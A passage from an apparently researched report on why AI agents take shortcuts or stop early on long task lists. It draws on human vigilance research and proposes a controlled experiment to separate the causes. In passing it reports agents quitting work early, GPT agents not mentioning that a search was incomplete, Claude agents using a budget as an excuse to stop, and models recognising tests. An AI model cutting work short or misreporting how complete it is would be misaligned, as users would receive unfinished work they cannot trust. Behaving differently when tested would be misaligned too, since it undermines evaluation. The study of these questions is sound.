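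| Searches allowed | Tracker | Average searches used | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | No | 7.9 | 10.3% |
| 30 | No | 13.8 | 10.5% |
| 100 | No | 14.2 | 12.6% |
| 10 | Yes | 8.5 | 12.8% |

Without the tracker, raising the limit from 30 to 100 hardly changed the number of searches. The agent stopped before its context was full because it had settled on an answer or seemed to be stuck. With the tracker and a limit of 100, accuracy rose to 14.6%. The tracker improved accuracy by 1.0 to 2.6 points in all nine combinations of three models and three sets of questions.

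The gains are small and may not all come from the count, because the tracker also included advice on how to use the allowance and an instruction to make the best use of resources. The agent may also have been right to stop in many cases. If fourteen searches have produced a plausible answer, eighty more may add little, whereas if eighty files are still unread, it is clear exactly what work remains.

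These results seem to contradict the Redwood Research essay's report that Claude agents used a budget as an excuse to stop. Both could be true, because a message that 86 searches remain encourages more work, while a message that the context is nearly full encourages the agent to wrap up. An agent that responds to these messages isn't simply stopping after a fixed amount of work.

### Which early stops need this explanation?

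The only direct evidence that models learn when to stop comes from experiments that changed a model's training. These experiments used small models on long texts, short web tasks and puzzles. For the leading agents, we have to infer the cause from behaviour, and many of their early stops could have other causes.

In one example, GPT-5.6 Sol decided to stop after 11 of 81 pages. SkillHorizon's instructions permitted incomplete submissions, so the model may have treated a partial result as acceptable. Running the same tasks without that permission would test this. The GPT agents that wrote rules instead of reading 290,000 documents may have been trying to save the user money, but if so, they should have mentioned that the search could be incomplete.

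Sonnet 4.5's shortcuts could also be a reasonable response to a wrong estimate of how many tokens it has left. An agent with only a few thousand tokens left should save its results and finish, so the decision to wrap up may be sound even if the estimate is wrong.

A learned habit better explains why Qwen3.7-Max handed control back to an absent user after the first stage of its research task. Handing control back after each stage is normal in a conversation, and chat training contains many examples of it.

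A single stopping point for all models and harnesses is unlikely. Grok 4.6 made 3,571 tool calls in one successful run, and GPT-5.6 Sol finished far more finance tasks in Codex than in another harness. If GPT-5.6 Sol has learned when to stop, the rule must depend on the harness as well as the amount of work. Perhaps OpenAI trained the model in an environment similar to Codex, and it learned to keep working there.

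To settle the question for current models, researchers would need to know how long the training runs were, whether the reward penalised length, and how graders scored incomplete or cut-off runs. It would also help to give the same task list to versions of a model saved before and after reinforcement learning and compare their stopping hazards. Logs alone may not be enough, because an agent that learned to quit can leave the same logs as one that judged the remaining work not worth doing.

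## How do people perform as a repetitive task goes on?

People also tend to do worse as a repetitive task continues, and psychologists have studied this decline since the 1940s. Most of their explanations involve tiredness, boredom or wandering thoughts, which don't easily apply to a language model. Their methods are more useful here, because psychologists had to separate several causes that all produce the same decline.

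### Watching a clock

In 1943 the British Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth why its radar operators were missing German submarines. Mackworth built a test, which Shalev describes in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. A pointer moved around a blank dial one step per second, and participants had to report whenever it skipped a step. It skipped 12 times in 20 minutes, or about once every 100 moves.

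Participants missed more skips after the first half hour, and their performance stayed low for the rest of the two-hour session. Psychologists call this decline in detecting rare signals over time the vigilance decrement. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) plots results from three laboratories. Detection fell from about 85% to 75% in one, and from around 70% to just above 50% in the other two.

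A 30-minute break after the first half hour restored performance completely. Another group was waiting for a telephone call, and their detection rose sharply when it came after an hour and urged them to try harder. Klein and Feltmate credit the interruption, since urging people to be attentive had no effect by itself. Mackworth also warned some participants to expect more signals when a second display showed an aircraft entering a danger zone, but the warning made no difference.

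Performance usually declines fastest at the start. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, combined 37 studies and found that when people watched for a stationary signal, their performance fell only slightly and had essentially stopped falling after about 35 minutes. Moving signals produced larger losses, which Teichner attributed to tired eyes. However, Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, report that many individuals don't follow the group's pattern. Similarly, an average over an agent's runs can show a gradual decline that occurs in no single run.

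### Why do people get worse?

According to one family of theories, watching for rare signals is hard work that uses up a limited mental resource. Performance often declines more over time when the task is more demanding or people are short of sleep, which supports these theories.

Other researchers think performance drops because the task is dull, so people get bored and their attention drifts to their own thoughts. Participants report more off-task thoughts as a session goes on, and in some experiments they did better when the researchers made the task more varied or gave them a second one. Resource control theory combines the two ideas. In this theory, the amount of mental resource stays constant, but people become less able to keep it on the task.

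Kurzban and colleagues proposed a more economic explanation in 2013. A person can do only a few things at once, so working on one task means giving up others. As *Inattention over time-on-task* (2025) summarises the theory, the value of persisting with a task generally falls over time while the value of the alternatives rises. In this theory, boredom signals the change and leads people to shift their effort elsewhere.

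The effect of incentives favours theories of this last kind. *Anticipation of Monetary Reward Can Attenuate the Vigilance Decrement* (2016) reports that the decline disappeared under some conditions when motivation stayed constant throughout the task, most reliably when participants stood to lose a large reward and had already done a ten-minute session. Money shouldn't restore a resource that has run out, but people might hold a reserve that they use only when the stakes are high. Hemmerich and colleagues describe a proposal that energy stored in the brain works this way.

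These explanations can all be partly right, and different ones may matter in different tasks. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek still count the cause of the decline among the field's central open questions in their September 2026 editorial, *Advances in vigilance research*.

### Seeing a signal and reporting it

Someone who reports fewer signals may have become worse at recognising them, or may now want stronger evidence before reporting one. Signal detection theory separates the two possibilities. It assumes that every event produces some evidence that a signal is present. Signals produce more on average, but the amount varies, so a weak signal can look like a harmless event. The observer reports a signal whenever the evidence exceeds a cutoff, called the criterion.

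Researchers estimate both quantities from two rates. The hit rate, H, is the share of signals that the observer reports, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of harmless events that the observer reports. For an agent checking files, H would be the share of defective files it flags, and F would be the share of defect-free files it flags.

Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average evidence for a signal and for a harmless event:

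d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The criterion, measured from the midpoint between those two averages, is

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2.

Here z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. It is 0 for 50%, 1.28 for 90% and −1.28 for 10%. A positive c means the observer is reluctant to report.

Suppose an observer starts a watch with 90% hits and 10% false alarms. Since z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.10) is −1.28, sensitivity is 1.28 + 1.28 = 2.56, and the criterion is 0. Later the observer has 70% hits and 2% false alarms. Since z(0.70) is 0.52 and z(0.02) is −2.05, sensitivity is still about 2.6, but the criterion has moved to 0.76. The observer can distinguish signals from noise as well as before but has become more reluctant to report them.

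The same fall in hits could have other causes:

| What happened | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the watch | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0 |
| The observer became more reluctant to report | 70% | 2% | 2.58 | 0.76 |
| The observer became worse at telling events apart | 70% | 30% | 1.05 | 0 |
| The observer ignored 22% of events and reported nothing during them | 70% | 8% | 1.93 | 0.44 |

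In the last row, the observer sees just as well and applies the same standards whenever they are paying attention. The formulas still give a lower sensitivity and a stricter criterion, because they are based on the assumption that the observer judged every event.

Greater reluctance can also be sensible. If one event in eight is a signal, moving from the first row to the second raises overall accuracy from 90% to 94.5%, because the observer makes far fewer mistakes on the harmless events. An observer who wants to be right as often as possible should set c at about

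ln((1 − p) / p) / d′,

where p is the share of events that are signals. With p at one in eight and d′ at 2.56, this gives 0.76.

Some of the vigilance decrement may come from people learning how rare the signals are. Practice sessions often contain far more signals than the real test, so participants begin by expecting too many and then adjust. Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of 30 published studies that strongly supported this explanation. If it is right, much of the decline in those studies would reflect participants correcting their expectations.

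### Does sensitivity really fall?

In 1995, See and colleagues combined 42 studies that reported a measure of sensitivity, covering 138 experimental conditions. Sensitivity fell in the vast majority of conditions. The average fall was 0.71 times the typical unexplained variation in the scores. Earlier reviewers had found such losses mainly in fast tasks that made people compare each event with a remembered standard, but See and colleagues found them in many other tasks too.

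The main objection is that false alarms are very rare in most vigilance tasks. Suppose an observer's sensitivity stays at 4 while the criterion moves from 1 to 1.5. Hits fall from 84% to 69%, and false alarms fall from 0.13% to 0.02%. With 200 harmless events in each part of the watch, the observer will probably raise no false alarms in either. Researchers would then see hits fall while false alarms stay at zero, and may conclude that sensitivity has dropped. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, therefore argue for tasks that produce more false alarms.

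Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment of this kind by Thomson and colleagues. Participants watched a series of words and reported any that named a four-legged creature. For one group, some of the other words named creatures without four legs, which were easier to confuse with the targets. Both groups seemed to lose sensitivity when the researchers counted all the responses. But when the researchers compared only the targets with the confusable words, they found no loss of sensitivity, only a change in the criterion.

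McCarley and Yamani took a different approach in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement* (2021). They used signals of different strengths and plotted how often people reported each strength. The result is an S-shaped curve, and each possible cause changes a different part of it:

- A stricter criterion moves the curve sideways, so people need a stronger signal before they report it.
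- Lower sensitivity makes the curve less steep.
- Lapses, in which people stop paying attention altogether, lower the top of the curve, because people then miss even obvious signals.

Among 99 young adults, the researchers found all three changes between the first and last parts of the task. *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, a later experiment with 356 people, found a stricter criterion and more lapses, but decisive evidence against a loss of sensitivity, even though its fast, demanding task should have encouraged one. The paper also reanalysed data from an earlier study and attributed the apparent loss of sensitivity there to an unsuitable model. *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, which reanalysed 553 people's results on another task, also points to the criterion and lapses.

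So people probably miss more signals mainly because they become more reluctant to report them and sometimes stop paying attention. Sensitivity may still fall in some tasks, and Klein and Feltmate think rejecting that idea altogether goes too far.

### Reading numbers and comparing faces

Most vigilance experiments use faint lights, brief sounds or small differences in size. An agent's work is closer to reading, and experiments with reading tasks have much less consistent results. In one set of experiments with pairs of digits, people detected fewer signals over time when the rule for identifying a signal was simple, but more over time when it was complex. Other researchers failed to reproduce the improvement.

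In *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, Gyles, Yamani and McCarley asked people to judge columns of four three-digit numbers. Each column came from one of two overlapping distributions, and participants pressed a key when they thought it came from the "signal" distribution. Lapses were more common in the last four minutes than in the first four, but people were also more precise when they were paying attention. The two changes partly cancelled out, and the overall effect on responses was modest.

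In *Face matching in a long task* (2015), participants decided whether pairs of faces showed the same person. Over 25 blocks, accuracy fell steadily for pairs showing different people and rose for pairs showing the same person. Average accuracy also declined, so participants didn't just swap one kind of error for another. If the researchers had tested only same-person pairs, they would have concluded that people improved with time. Unlike the break in Mackworth's test, enforced rest breaks did not prevent the decline.

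An agent might likewise approve a growing share of files as it goes down a list. It would then do better on sound files and worse on defective ones, so its overall accuracy could rise if nearly all the files were sound.

### Long tests and questionnaires

Watching a pointer for skips differs from working through a task list because each skip lasts only a moment. Someone who looks away can't go back to it, whereas an unread file stays in the folder. Exams and questionnaires are closer to an agent's job because they have separate items that stay available, and people can choose how much effort to spend on each.

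In a 2009 web survey study, Galesic and Bosnjak told people that the survey would take 10, 20 or 30 minutes and varied the order of the question blocks. Fewer people started or finished the survey when they expected it to take longer. When questions came later in the survey, people answered them faster, wrote less in reply to open questions, and gave more uniform answers to sets of similar ones.

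The survey's announced length could put people off before they started, much as the size of the job seemed to affect Gemini 3.8 Flash in its booking tasks. People also put less effort into the same questions when those questions came later, which is a position effect. The later answers were not necessarily less accurate, because a survey about opinions has no answer key.

PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, puts the same questions at different places in different booklets, so researchers can compare how students do on a question when it comes early and when it comes late. Studies of PISA have repeatedly found that students are less likely to answer a question correctly when it comes later. Debeer and colleagues (2014) found that the size of the decline in the 2009 reading test varied between students, schools and countries. PISA results don't affect students' grades, so some of the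 decline may be a loss of motivation. Some students also run out of time. As with agents, the measured decline depends partly on whether researchers count unreached questions as wrong or leave them out.

Test researchers use response times to look for rapid guessing, in which a student answers too quickly to have read and considered the question. A rapid guess can be right by luck, so researchers can't reliably detect this shortcut from the score alone.

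In *Does it matter if you answer slowly?*, Verbić measured response times for 926 primary-school pupils on a 32-question test without time pressure. Four versions of the test presented the same four sections in rotated order. The table gives the median time, in seconds, for the four questions that opened a section.

| Question | 1st in the test | 9th | 17th | 25th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 69 | 36 | 34 | 34 |
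| 27 | 56 | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| 15 | 30 | 25.5 | 24 | 23 |
| 16 | 85 | 60 | 58.5 | 58 |

Pupils were much slower on the first question and then kept a nearly constant pace. Anyone who compared only the first and twenty-fifth places might conclude that effort had fallen by as much as half, but nearly all of the change happened by the ninth. Verbić calls it a warm-up effect. (The first item in a batch was also unusual in Xie and Alanwar's experiments with language models, though for a different reason.)

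On some difficult questions, wrong answers took less time than right ones. Verbić suggests that pupils who couldn't find the answer gave up and guessed. This shortcut depends on difficulty, so any test that put the hard questions last would show a false position effect.

Pupils slowed down again on the last few questions. Verbić thinks they were taking more care because they could see the end. This is unconfirmed, because Verbić didn't compare accuracy by position, and pupils could return to earlier questions or hesitate before handing in the test. But vigilance research also finds a recovery near a known end, which psychologists call an end spurt. People may hold back some effort while they don't know how long a job will last, or continuing may seem easier when little remains. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the opposite and wrapped up early, apparently because it estimated that its context was nearly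 full, although reaching a context limit is different from reaching the end of a list.

### Parole hearings before a break

Rotating the items matters because the order of real work is rarely random. In the best-known example, Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011) examined 1,112 parole rulings by eight Israeli judges whose days had two meal breaks. The judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of the day and after each break, but the share fell almost to zero by the end of each session. The researchers suggested that repeated decisions had tired the judges, who then chose the easier option of refusing.

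In a reply published the same year, Weinshall-Margel and Shapard pointed out that the cases didn't come in random order. The parole boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and prisoners without a lawyer, who were less likely to get parole, usually came last. Suppose judges grant 35% of requests from prisoners with a lawyer and 15% from those without. If eight prisoners with lawyers come before four without, the approval rate drops by 20 percentage points at the ninth case, even if the judge hasn't tired. Danziger and colleagues answered that the decline remained when they took legal representation into account.

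Glöckner (2016) showed that the timing of breaks could also produce some of the decline. Favourable rulings took about seven minutes on average, compared with five for refusals. If a judge avoids starting a long case just before a break, the last cases in a session will mostly be short, and short cases are more often refusals. Glöckner's simulations suggested that the original study had overestimated the effect, but they didn't rule it out.

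The same problem arises when agents choose their own order or stop near a limit. If an agent leaves the hardest files until last, those files will contain more errors even if it works equally carefully throughout. If it avoids starting a long file when little budget remains, the last files it completes will be unusually short and may look like hurried work.

Comparing workers who choose different task sequences can mislead. Kagan (2026), in *What's in a Queue?*, paid people to fill simulated grocery orders of three sizes. When people could choose the sequence, those who filled easy orders first made more mistakes. But error-prone people were more likely to choose this sequence, and Kagan found no link between picking easy orders and errors after accounting for differences between people. When Kagan required everyone in a group to fill easy orders first, they made about 30% fewer errors than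 groups that filled orders as they arrived or chose for themselves. Comparing AI models that each choose their own sequence could mislead in the same way.

### What carries over to language models

Most of the measures from this research have a counterpart in the record of an agent's run, and some are easier to observe there:

| Research on people | Record of an agent's run |
|---|---|
| Hits and false alarms at each stage of a watch | Defective and sound files flagged at each place in the list |
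| Lapses, inferred from missed obvious signals | Files the agent never opened |
| Response time on each question | Reasoning tokens, tool calls and lines read for each item |
| Rapid guesses | Verdicts on files the agent barely read |
| People who abandon a survey | Early stops |

The comparison with agents is inexact for lapses of attention, because an agent can open a file and still fail to use what it contains, and the log would not show this.

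The biological explanations do not apply to AI models. A model's weights, the numbers set in training, stay the same throughout a run, and it has no eyes to tire or brain energy to run down. Even among animals, the decline in performance seems to depend on biology. Klein and Feltmate describe dolphins that kept detecting tones for at least 120 hours, probably because they can sleep with one half of the brain at a time.

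An agent's context does change during a run, so the predictions about rest are different for agents than for people. Half an hour away from the clock restored the performance of Mackworth's participants, but pausing an agent for half an hour should have no effect if it resumes with the same context. Clearing the context might help even without a pause.

The theory of rising opportunity costs applies only loosely to AI agents. An agent partway through a list isn't giving up a more enjoyable activity, unless its tools offer one. But if training penalised long runs, the agent could learn a similar trade-off. The resulting behaviour might look like boredom, but it would come from the training reward rather than from how the agent spent the last hour.

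Mao (2026), in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure*, uses vigilance research as a source of hypotheses, not as an explanation. Three small models made repeated tool calls, which failed at rates between one in five and one in 10,000. Mao expected the models to explain failures at greater length as they became rarer, then to neglect them once they became extremely rare. When the models had to explain each failure immediately, their explanations lengthened at first, peaking at 28.4 words when one call in twenty failed. At the three lowest failure rates, they stayed at 17 to 19 words and didn't show the expected neglect. The experiment varied how rare failures were, not how far into the run they occurred, so it doesn't test for a vigilance decrement.

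People doing a repetitive checking task can learn to expect that nothing is wrong, and a model could plausibly do the same without getting tired. After an agent has marked forty files as sound, its context contains forty examples of that verdict. It may then need stronger evidence to call the next file defective, either because it has sensibly concluded that defects are rare or because it is continuing the pattern of its earlier answers. Xie and Alanwar found that a model's earlier verdicts affect its later ones even when the items are unrelated. If this happens over a long list, the agent should miss more defects but also raise fewer false alarms. Anyone who counted only the defects it found would mistake its stricter criterion for a loss of care.

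## What experiment would tell the causes apart?

A small team could tell several of the causes apart with one task, one model, one harness and a few hundred runs. The team should score each item separately, present the items in random order, and change one suspected cause at a time.

### Forty expense claims

Suppose an agent has to check 40 expense claims, each with four receipts in separate files. The prompt lists each claim with the dates of its business trip, and a claim is faulty if any receipt is dated outside the trip. Half of the claims are faulty, and a program can check every verdict.

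The faulty receipt is equally likely to be any of the four, so an agent that opens only two receipts per claim will miss about half of the faulty claims. The log records which receipts the agent opened, so the team can distinguish claims the agent skimmed from claims it read in full and misjudged.

The team should first run each claim alone, perhaps 20 times, and keep only those that the agent nearly always gets right. Otherwise, some late errors could come from claims that the agent can't handle in any position. Chen and colleagues similarly filtered the items in their multi-instance tasks, and between 89% and nearly 100% of the items passed, depending on the task.

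The harness gives the agent the next claim only on request, so the agent can't choose its own order. It can still skip receipts, leave out a verdict or end the run. The instructions require a full check of every claim, and the real limits on tokens and tool calls are much higher than the job needs. At 300 tokens per receipt, the whole list takes 48,000 tokens, which fits easily in current context windows.

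The harness shuffles the claims in every run. Over 60 runs, each claim should appear about 15 times in the first ten places and about 15 times in the last ten. Rose, Nagy and colleagues (2019) used a stricter version of this design in *Modeling Multiple Item Context Effects With Generalized Linear Mixed Models*. They gave 1,632 students a computer-based test and balanced the order so that each question appeared equally often in every position it could occupy. Without random or balanced order, the late items may be harder than the early ones, which was one objection to the parole study.

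Shuffling is much less useful if the team scores only a total. When Chen and colleagues asked which of two labels was more common among 2,000 texts, each of the 15 models had a gap of at least 40 percentage points between its best and worst order. Models generally did best when the texts with the more common label came first. But a random order spreads both labels through the list, so a model that relies on the early texts may still give the right answer.

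For each claim, the harness should record:

- its place in the prompt's list and in the order of work
- the number of tokens in the context when the agent received it
- the receipts opened, reasoning tokens and tool calls
- whether the verdict was right, wrong or missing
- whether the run ended there, and whether the agent or a limit ended it

### Six changes and their predictions

The table gives the main prediction of each explanation.

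| Change | Uneven attention | Accumulated text | Learned stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add filler after each claim | Lower accuracy if the filler draws attention away from the trip dates | A steeper decline in accuracy if the amount of text matters | Earlier stops if the habit depends on tokens, no change if it depends on the number of claims |
| Clear the context after each claim | Less decline, because the dates are always close to the current claim | Little or no decline | Later stops if the habit depends on the work visible in the context |
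| Move a claim's entry in the prompt but keep its place in the order of work | Accuracy depends on the entry's place, and is probably lowest in the middle | No change | No change |
| Replace earlier verdicts with correct or faulty ones | No difference between the two | Lower accuracy after faulty verdicts if errors in the history matter | No difference between the two |
| State a false remaining budget | No change | No change | Less effort and earlier stops when the budget seems small |
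| Hide the length of the list | No change | No change | Different effort or stopping if the agent reacts to the size of the job or the approach of its end |

Moving entries in the prompt needs no extra runs, because the harness can shuffle the prompt's list separately from the order in which the agent checks the claims. The claim listed 35th may then be the third one the agent checks.

The filler test separates the effect of the amount of text from the effect of the number of claims. The team could add filler before claim 20 until it has as much text before it as claim 40 normally has. If the amount of text causes the decline, the agent should handle claim 20 about as badly as it normally handles claim 40. If the number of claims causes it, the agent should handle claim 20 about as well as it did without the filler. The filler should probably be other people's receipts, since neutral sentences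 did little harm in earlier tests.

Filler should lower accuracy somewhat whether the cause is uneven attention or accumulated text. To tell the two apart, experimenters can have the harness repeat the trip dates next to each claim. If accuracy recovers, the model was probably losing track of the dates in the prompt.

Clearing the context is the least informative change because it could help under all three explanations. The team would learn more by running two versions of it and telling the agent in only one of them how many claims it has finished. If the agent quits early only when it sees the count, it is reacting to the amount of work done, not to accumulated text.

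The harness can replace earlier verdicts by starting the agent at claim 31 with a prepared record of the first 30, as Sinha and colleagues did with running totals. A third version of the record should contain correct verdicts, each reached after opening only one receipt. If the agent then opens fewer receipts, it may be copying the low effort in the record. In an ordinary log, that would look like a learned habit of cutting work short, even though the context would be the cause.

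### False budgets and neutral sentences

Any change to a prompt, even an irrelevant one, can affect a model. Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, had a coding model repair small programs under one fixed token limit and varied only the prompt. The model succeeded in 53.5% of runs when the prompt didn't mention the limit, 57.9% when it did, and 60.7% when it instead included an unrelated sentence of about the same length. The improvement from mentioning the limit may therefore not have come from knowing the budget. For the same reason, each altered prompt in the expense study needs a matching version with a neutral sentence.

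Nabi and colleagues also tested a false budget by telling the model that it had 1,532 tokens without enforcing the limit. The model still used 9,281 tokens on average, compared with 10,088 when the prompt mentioned no budget, and its success rate rose slightly. *Mind the Cap* (2026), a study of reasoning in several languages, found a similarly weak effect when it kept the real limit at 2,048 tokens and announced limits of 128, 256 or 2,048. Only one of the four main comparisons showed an effect, and in that one the model was more accurate when the announced limit was lower. A machine-readable budget tag had no detectable effect, so the expense study should state the budget in an ordinary sentence.

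If a false budget makes the agent stop early, that would show that early stopping depends on the budget the agent is told it has, rather than on a bad habit from training.

To test training directly, researchers have to change it. *Back to Basics* did this with the web agent that had learned from short episodes. On one benchmark, that training had cut the agent's median run from 40 actions to 8. When the researchers removed the final "done" step from the training examples, the agent used its whole budget of 40 actions in 96% of runs. The "done" steps therefore caused the early stopping. But the success rate hardly changed (22.5% versus 20.3%), so early stopping wasn't the main reason for failure.

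### Does accuracy fall within the list?

The team can estimate the effect of position with a logistic regression, which predicts the log-odds of a correct verdict:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = aᵢ + b·x + c·m + T·(d + e·x)

Here p is the chance that the agent judges claim i correctly. The other terms are:

- aᵢ is a separate term for each claim, which accounts for its difficulty.
- x is the claim's place in the order of work, from 0 for the first to 1 for the last, and b is the effect of that place.
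- m is 1 if the claim's entry is in the middle half of the prompt's list and 0 otherwise, and c is the effect of being there.
- T is 1 in runs with the change under test and 0 in the comparison runs.
- d is the effect of the change on the first claim, and e is how much the change alters the effect of position.

If b is −0.75, a claim that the agent gets right 95% of the time in first place is one it gets right 90% of the time in last place. The most useful number for telling the causes apart is e. If filler lowers the log-odds equally at every place, d is negative and e is zero, so filler does harm but doesn't make the decline steeper.

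A straight line can miss a slow start or a sudden drop at the end, so the team should also compare four blocks of ten claims. They can analyze effort the same way, using the number of receipts opened as the outcome.

Rose and colleagues fitted a similar model to their students' answers and found that the effect of position depended strongly on the order in which students took mathematics, science and reading. An agent's list could have the same problem if it mixes different kinds of work, which is another reason to start with one kind.

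### When does the agent stop?

Stopping needs its own model. For every claim that a run reaches, the team records whether the agent ended the run there, then estimates the stopping hazard h:

ln(h / (1 − h)) = s + g·T

The term s has a separate value for each block of ten claims, and g is the effect of the change. A run that hits a limit counts as censored. The last claim is left out because stopping there is correct.

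*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* used this method on 84,540 runs of a game in which agents could take a small reward or wait for a larger one. That was enough data to fit a separate term for each of 20 steps. Sixty runs will contain far fewer stops, so fitting one term per block is more practical. Even if none of the 60 runs stops within a block, the true chance of stopping there could be as high as about 5%.

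The agents in that game also explained why they took the reward, but their explanations varied with the role the prompt gave them. Agents playing a child mostly cited impulse or craving (53.8%), while those playing an older person mostly weighed costs and benefits (63.8%). The expense study should therefore not rely on the agent's stated reason for stopping.

### Why completed claims can mislead

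Suppose half of the runs get 95% of claims right and always finish, while the other half get 80% right and stop halfway, after claim 20. Each run's accuracy stays constant, but overall accuracy on completed claims rises from 87.5% in the first half of the list to 95% in the second, because only the stronger runs remain. If the stronger runs instead fell from 95% to 88% in the second half, overall accuracy would still rise slightly, from 87.5% to 88%.

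Counting missing verdicts as wrong would instead lower accuracy from 87.5% to 47.5%, even though neither group had become less accurate on the claims it checked.

Educational researchers face the same choice when test-takers run out of time. Tijmstra and Bolsinova (2018), in *On the Importance of the Speed-Ability Trade-Off*, list three common solutions: ignore the unreached questions, mark them wrong, or model why they are missing. Liang, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Not-Reached Items in Cognitive Diagnostic Assessments*, take the third approach, because the questions people don't reach are often related to what they know.

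A small team can compare early and late claims within the runs that reached the last ten claims, and also report what share of the ongoing runs stopped at each claim. This comparison leaves out runs that got worse and then stopped before the last ten. The team could restart those runs with an instruction to continue, then score the remaining claims separately.

Rankings of models can also change when researchers separate how long a model works from how well it performs. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 665 runs of seven models on research-engineering tasks in *Long-Horizon Scaling*. The agent itself ended 66% of the runs. The two models that stopped earliest ranked last for improvement per hour of allotted time, but first and second for improvement per hour worked.

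Zheng and colleagues also found that agents tended to stop just after submitting work, whether or not the submission had improved their score. In the expense study, recording a verdict could similarly prompt an agent to stop. The verdict tool should therefore work the same way in every version, and its reply should not look like an end-of-job message.

### How many runs are enough?

With 60 runs, the first ten places and the last ten places each contain 600 outcomes. Suppose the agent gets 95% right in the first group and 90% in the last. If all the outcomes are independent, the standard error of the difference is

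√(0.95 × 0.05 / 600 + 0.90 × 0.10 / 600) ≈ 0.015,

or 1.5 percentage points. The difference of 5 points is 3.3 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

But outcomes in the same run are probably not independent. An agent that adopts a careless method at the start of a block may get several claims wrong. If the correlation between outcomes in a block of ten is 0.1, the variance grows by a factor called the design effect:

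1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9.

The standard error grows by a factor of the square root of 1.9, to about 2.1 points, so the difference is only about 2.4 standard errors. A 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 1 to 9 points. If the true decline is 5 points, a study of this size would detect it about two thirds of the time. Raising the chance of detection to 80% would take about 82 runs.

Ignoring this kind of correlation can make standard errors much too small. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found that the correct standard error for a reading test with several questions per passage was about three times the one calculated by treating every question as independent. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Messing, who found that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

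The simplest remedy is to resample whole runs. The team draws 60 runs at random with replacement, keeps all 40 claims from each, and redoes the analysis. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives the confidence interval. If runs that are good early also tend to be good late, this method accounts for that, which would make the comparison more precise. A regression can include a term for each run instead, but *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) notes that such a model uses one average level of correlation, even if some groups are much more correlated than others.

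Explaining a decline takes more runs than detecting one, because the team has to compare two declines, each with its own uncertainty. If clearing the context completely removed the 5-point decline, the difference between the two declines would be only about 1.8 standard errors with 60 runs per version and a design effect of 1.9. The team would need about 140 runs per version for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If the original decline were 10 points, 60 runs per version would be enough.

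The team should therefore run the unmodified task first and test the changes only if it finds a decline or early stops. It should also choose its main comparison in advance, because with six changes and several outcomes, at least one comparison could easily show an effect by chance. In one early test by Nabi and colleagues, on 18 programs, announcing a tight budget seemed to raise success by 7.4 points, but in a larger test on 136 programs it lowered success by 4.2 points.

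### What could still go wrong?

A model that reaches its output limit can seem to have become careless. In the test with 2,000 texts, two of the 15 models failed to give a valid answer in around 90% of runs or more, often because they had used all 20,000 permitted tokens. Chen and colleagues gave another model 100,000 tokens, and far fewer of its runs failed this way, but its accuracy still depended heavily on the order of the texts. A few runs of the expense study with a higher limit would show whether it has this problem.

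Shuffling can't help with logs of ordinary work, where claims may arrive sorted by size. In the same regression, the effect of difficulty would then look like an effect of position, unless the same claims appeared at different positions in other lists.

Agents may also learn from earlier claims. By claim 30, an agent may have found a quicker way to compare dates, so it uses fewer reasoning tokens without skipping any work. The team should count the drop in tokens as a shortcut only if the agent also opens fewer receipts or leaves out checks. Learning can also hide a decline in care if better technique makes up for it.

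The claims must not depend on each other. If two claims share a receipt or one refers to another, an early error can cause a later one, and clearing the context can remove information the agent needs. Sinha and colleagues note that keeping only the most recent turns works only when a task has no long-range dependencies.

Finally, the model may recognise that it is being tested and work more carefully than usual. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models whether transcripts came from evaluations or real use. Their AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, well above chance. Because the models were asked directly, this doesn't show whether they think about being tested during a task or change their behaviour.

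If recognizing the test affects every version equally, the comparisons remain useful, although the decline in real work may be larger than measured. The problem is worse if one version looks more artificial than another, as a false budget or a page of irrelevant receipts might. Even a neutral sentence can reveal that the task is a test. Nabi and colleagues' neutral sentence described the task as part of a batch of automated evaluations, and they couldn't rule out that this was why it helped.

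## What keeps an agent working to the end of a list?

Developers can often prevent late shortcuts without knowing what causes them. They can change what the agent sees, where it records its progress, its instructions about stopping, or who decides the job is finished. Few researchers have tested these remedies on long lists of separate items, so most of the evidence comes from related tasks and developers' experience.

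### Handing over one item at a time

A simple program can hold the list and restart the agent for each item, with only the instructions and that item in its context. Because the program controls the loop, the agent can't stop after 41 files and leave 59 unopened. Text from earlier items can't build up, and earlier verdicts can't influence later ones. Voting over shuffled batches only partly prevented that influence. The program that sent every document to GPT-6 Luna in small batches found nearly as many matches as Claude Opus 5.5 did, at about a tenth of the cost. An agent can still check a file carelessly, but that should be no more likely for file 50 than for file 1.

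Using a fresh context for each item doesn't have to cost more than using one long context. Suppose an agent checks 50 files of 1,000 tokens each, with 2,000 tokens of instructions and one model call per file. In a single growing context, the model processes all the earlier text again at every call. With Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic charges $0.25 per million tokens for repeated text, which is 2.5% of the normal $10 input price. The new text would cost $0.52 and the repeated text $0.33, totaling $0.85. With a fresh context for each file, only the instructions repeat, and the total is about $0.54. These totals exclude the model's output and any charge for storing the text. Fresh contexts become expensive when the agent has to rediscover background each time, such as how the parts of a large codebase fit together.

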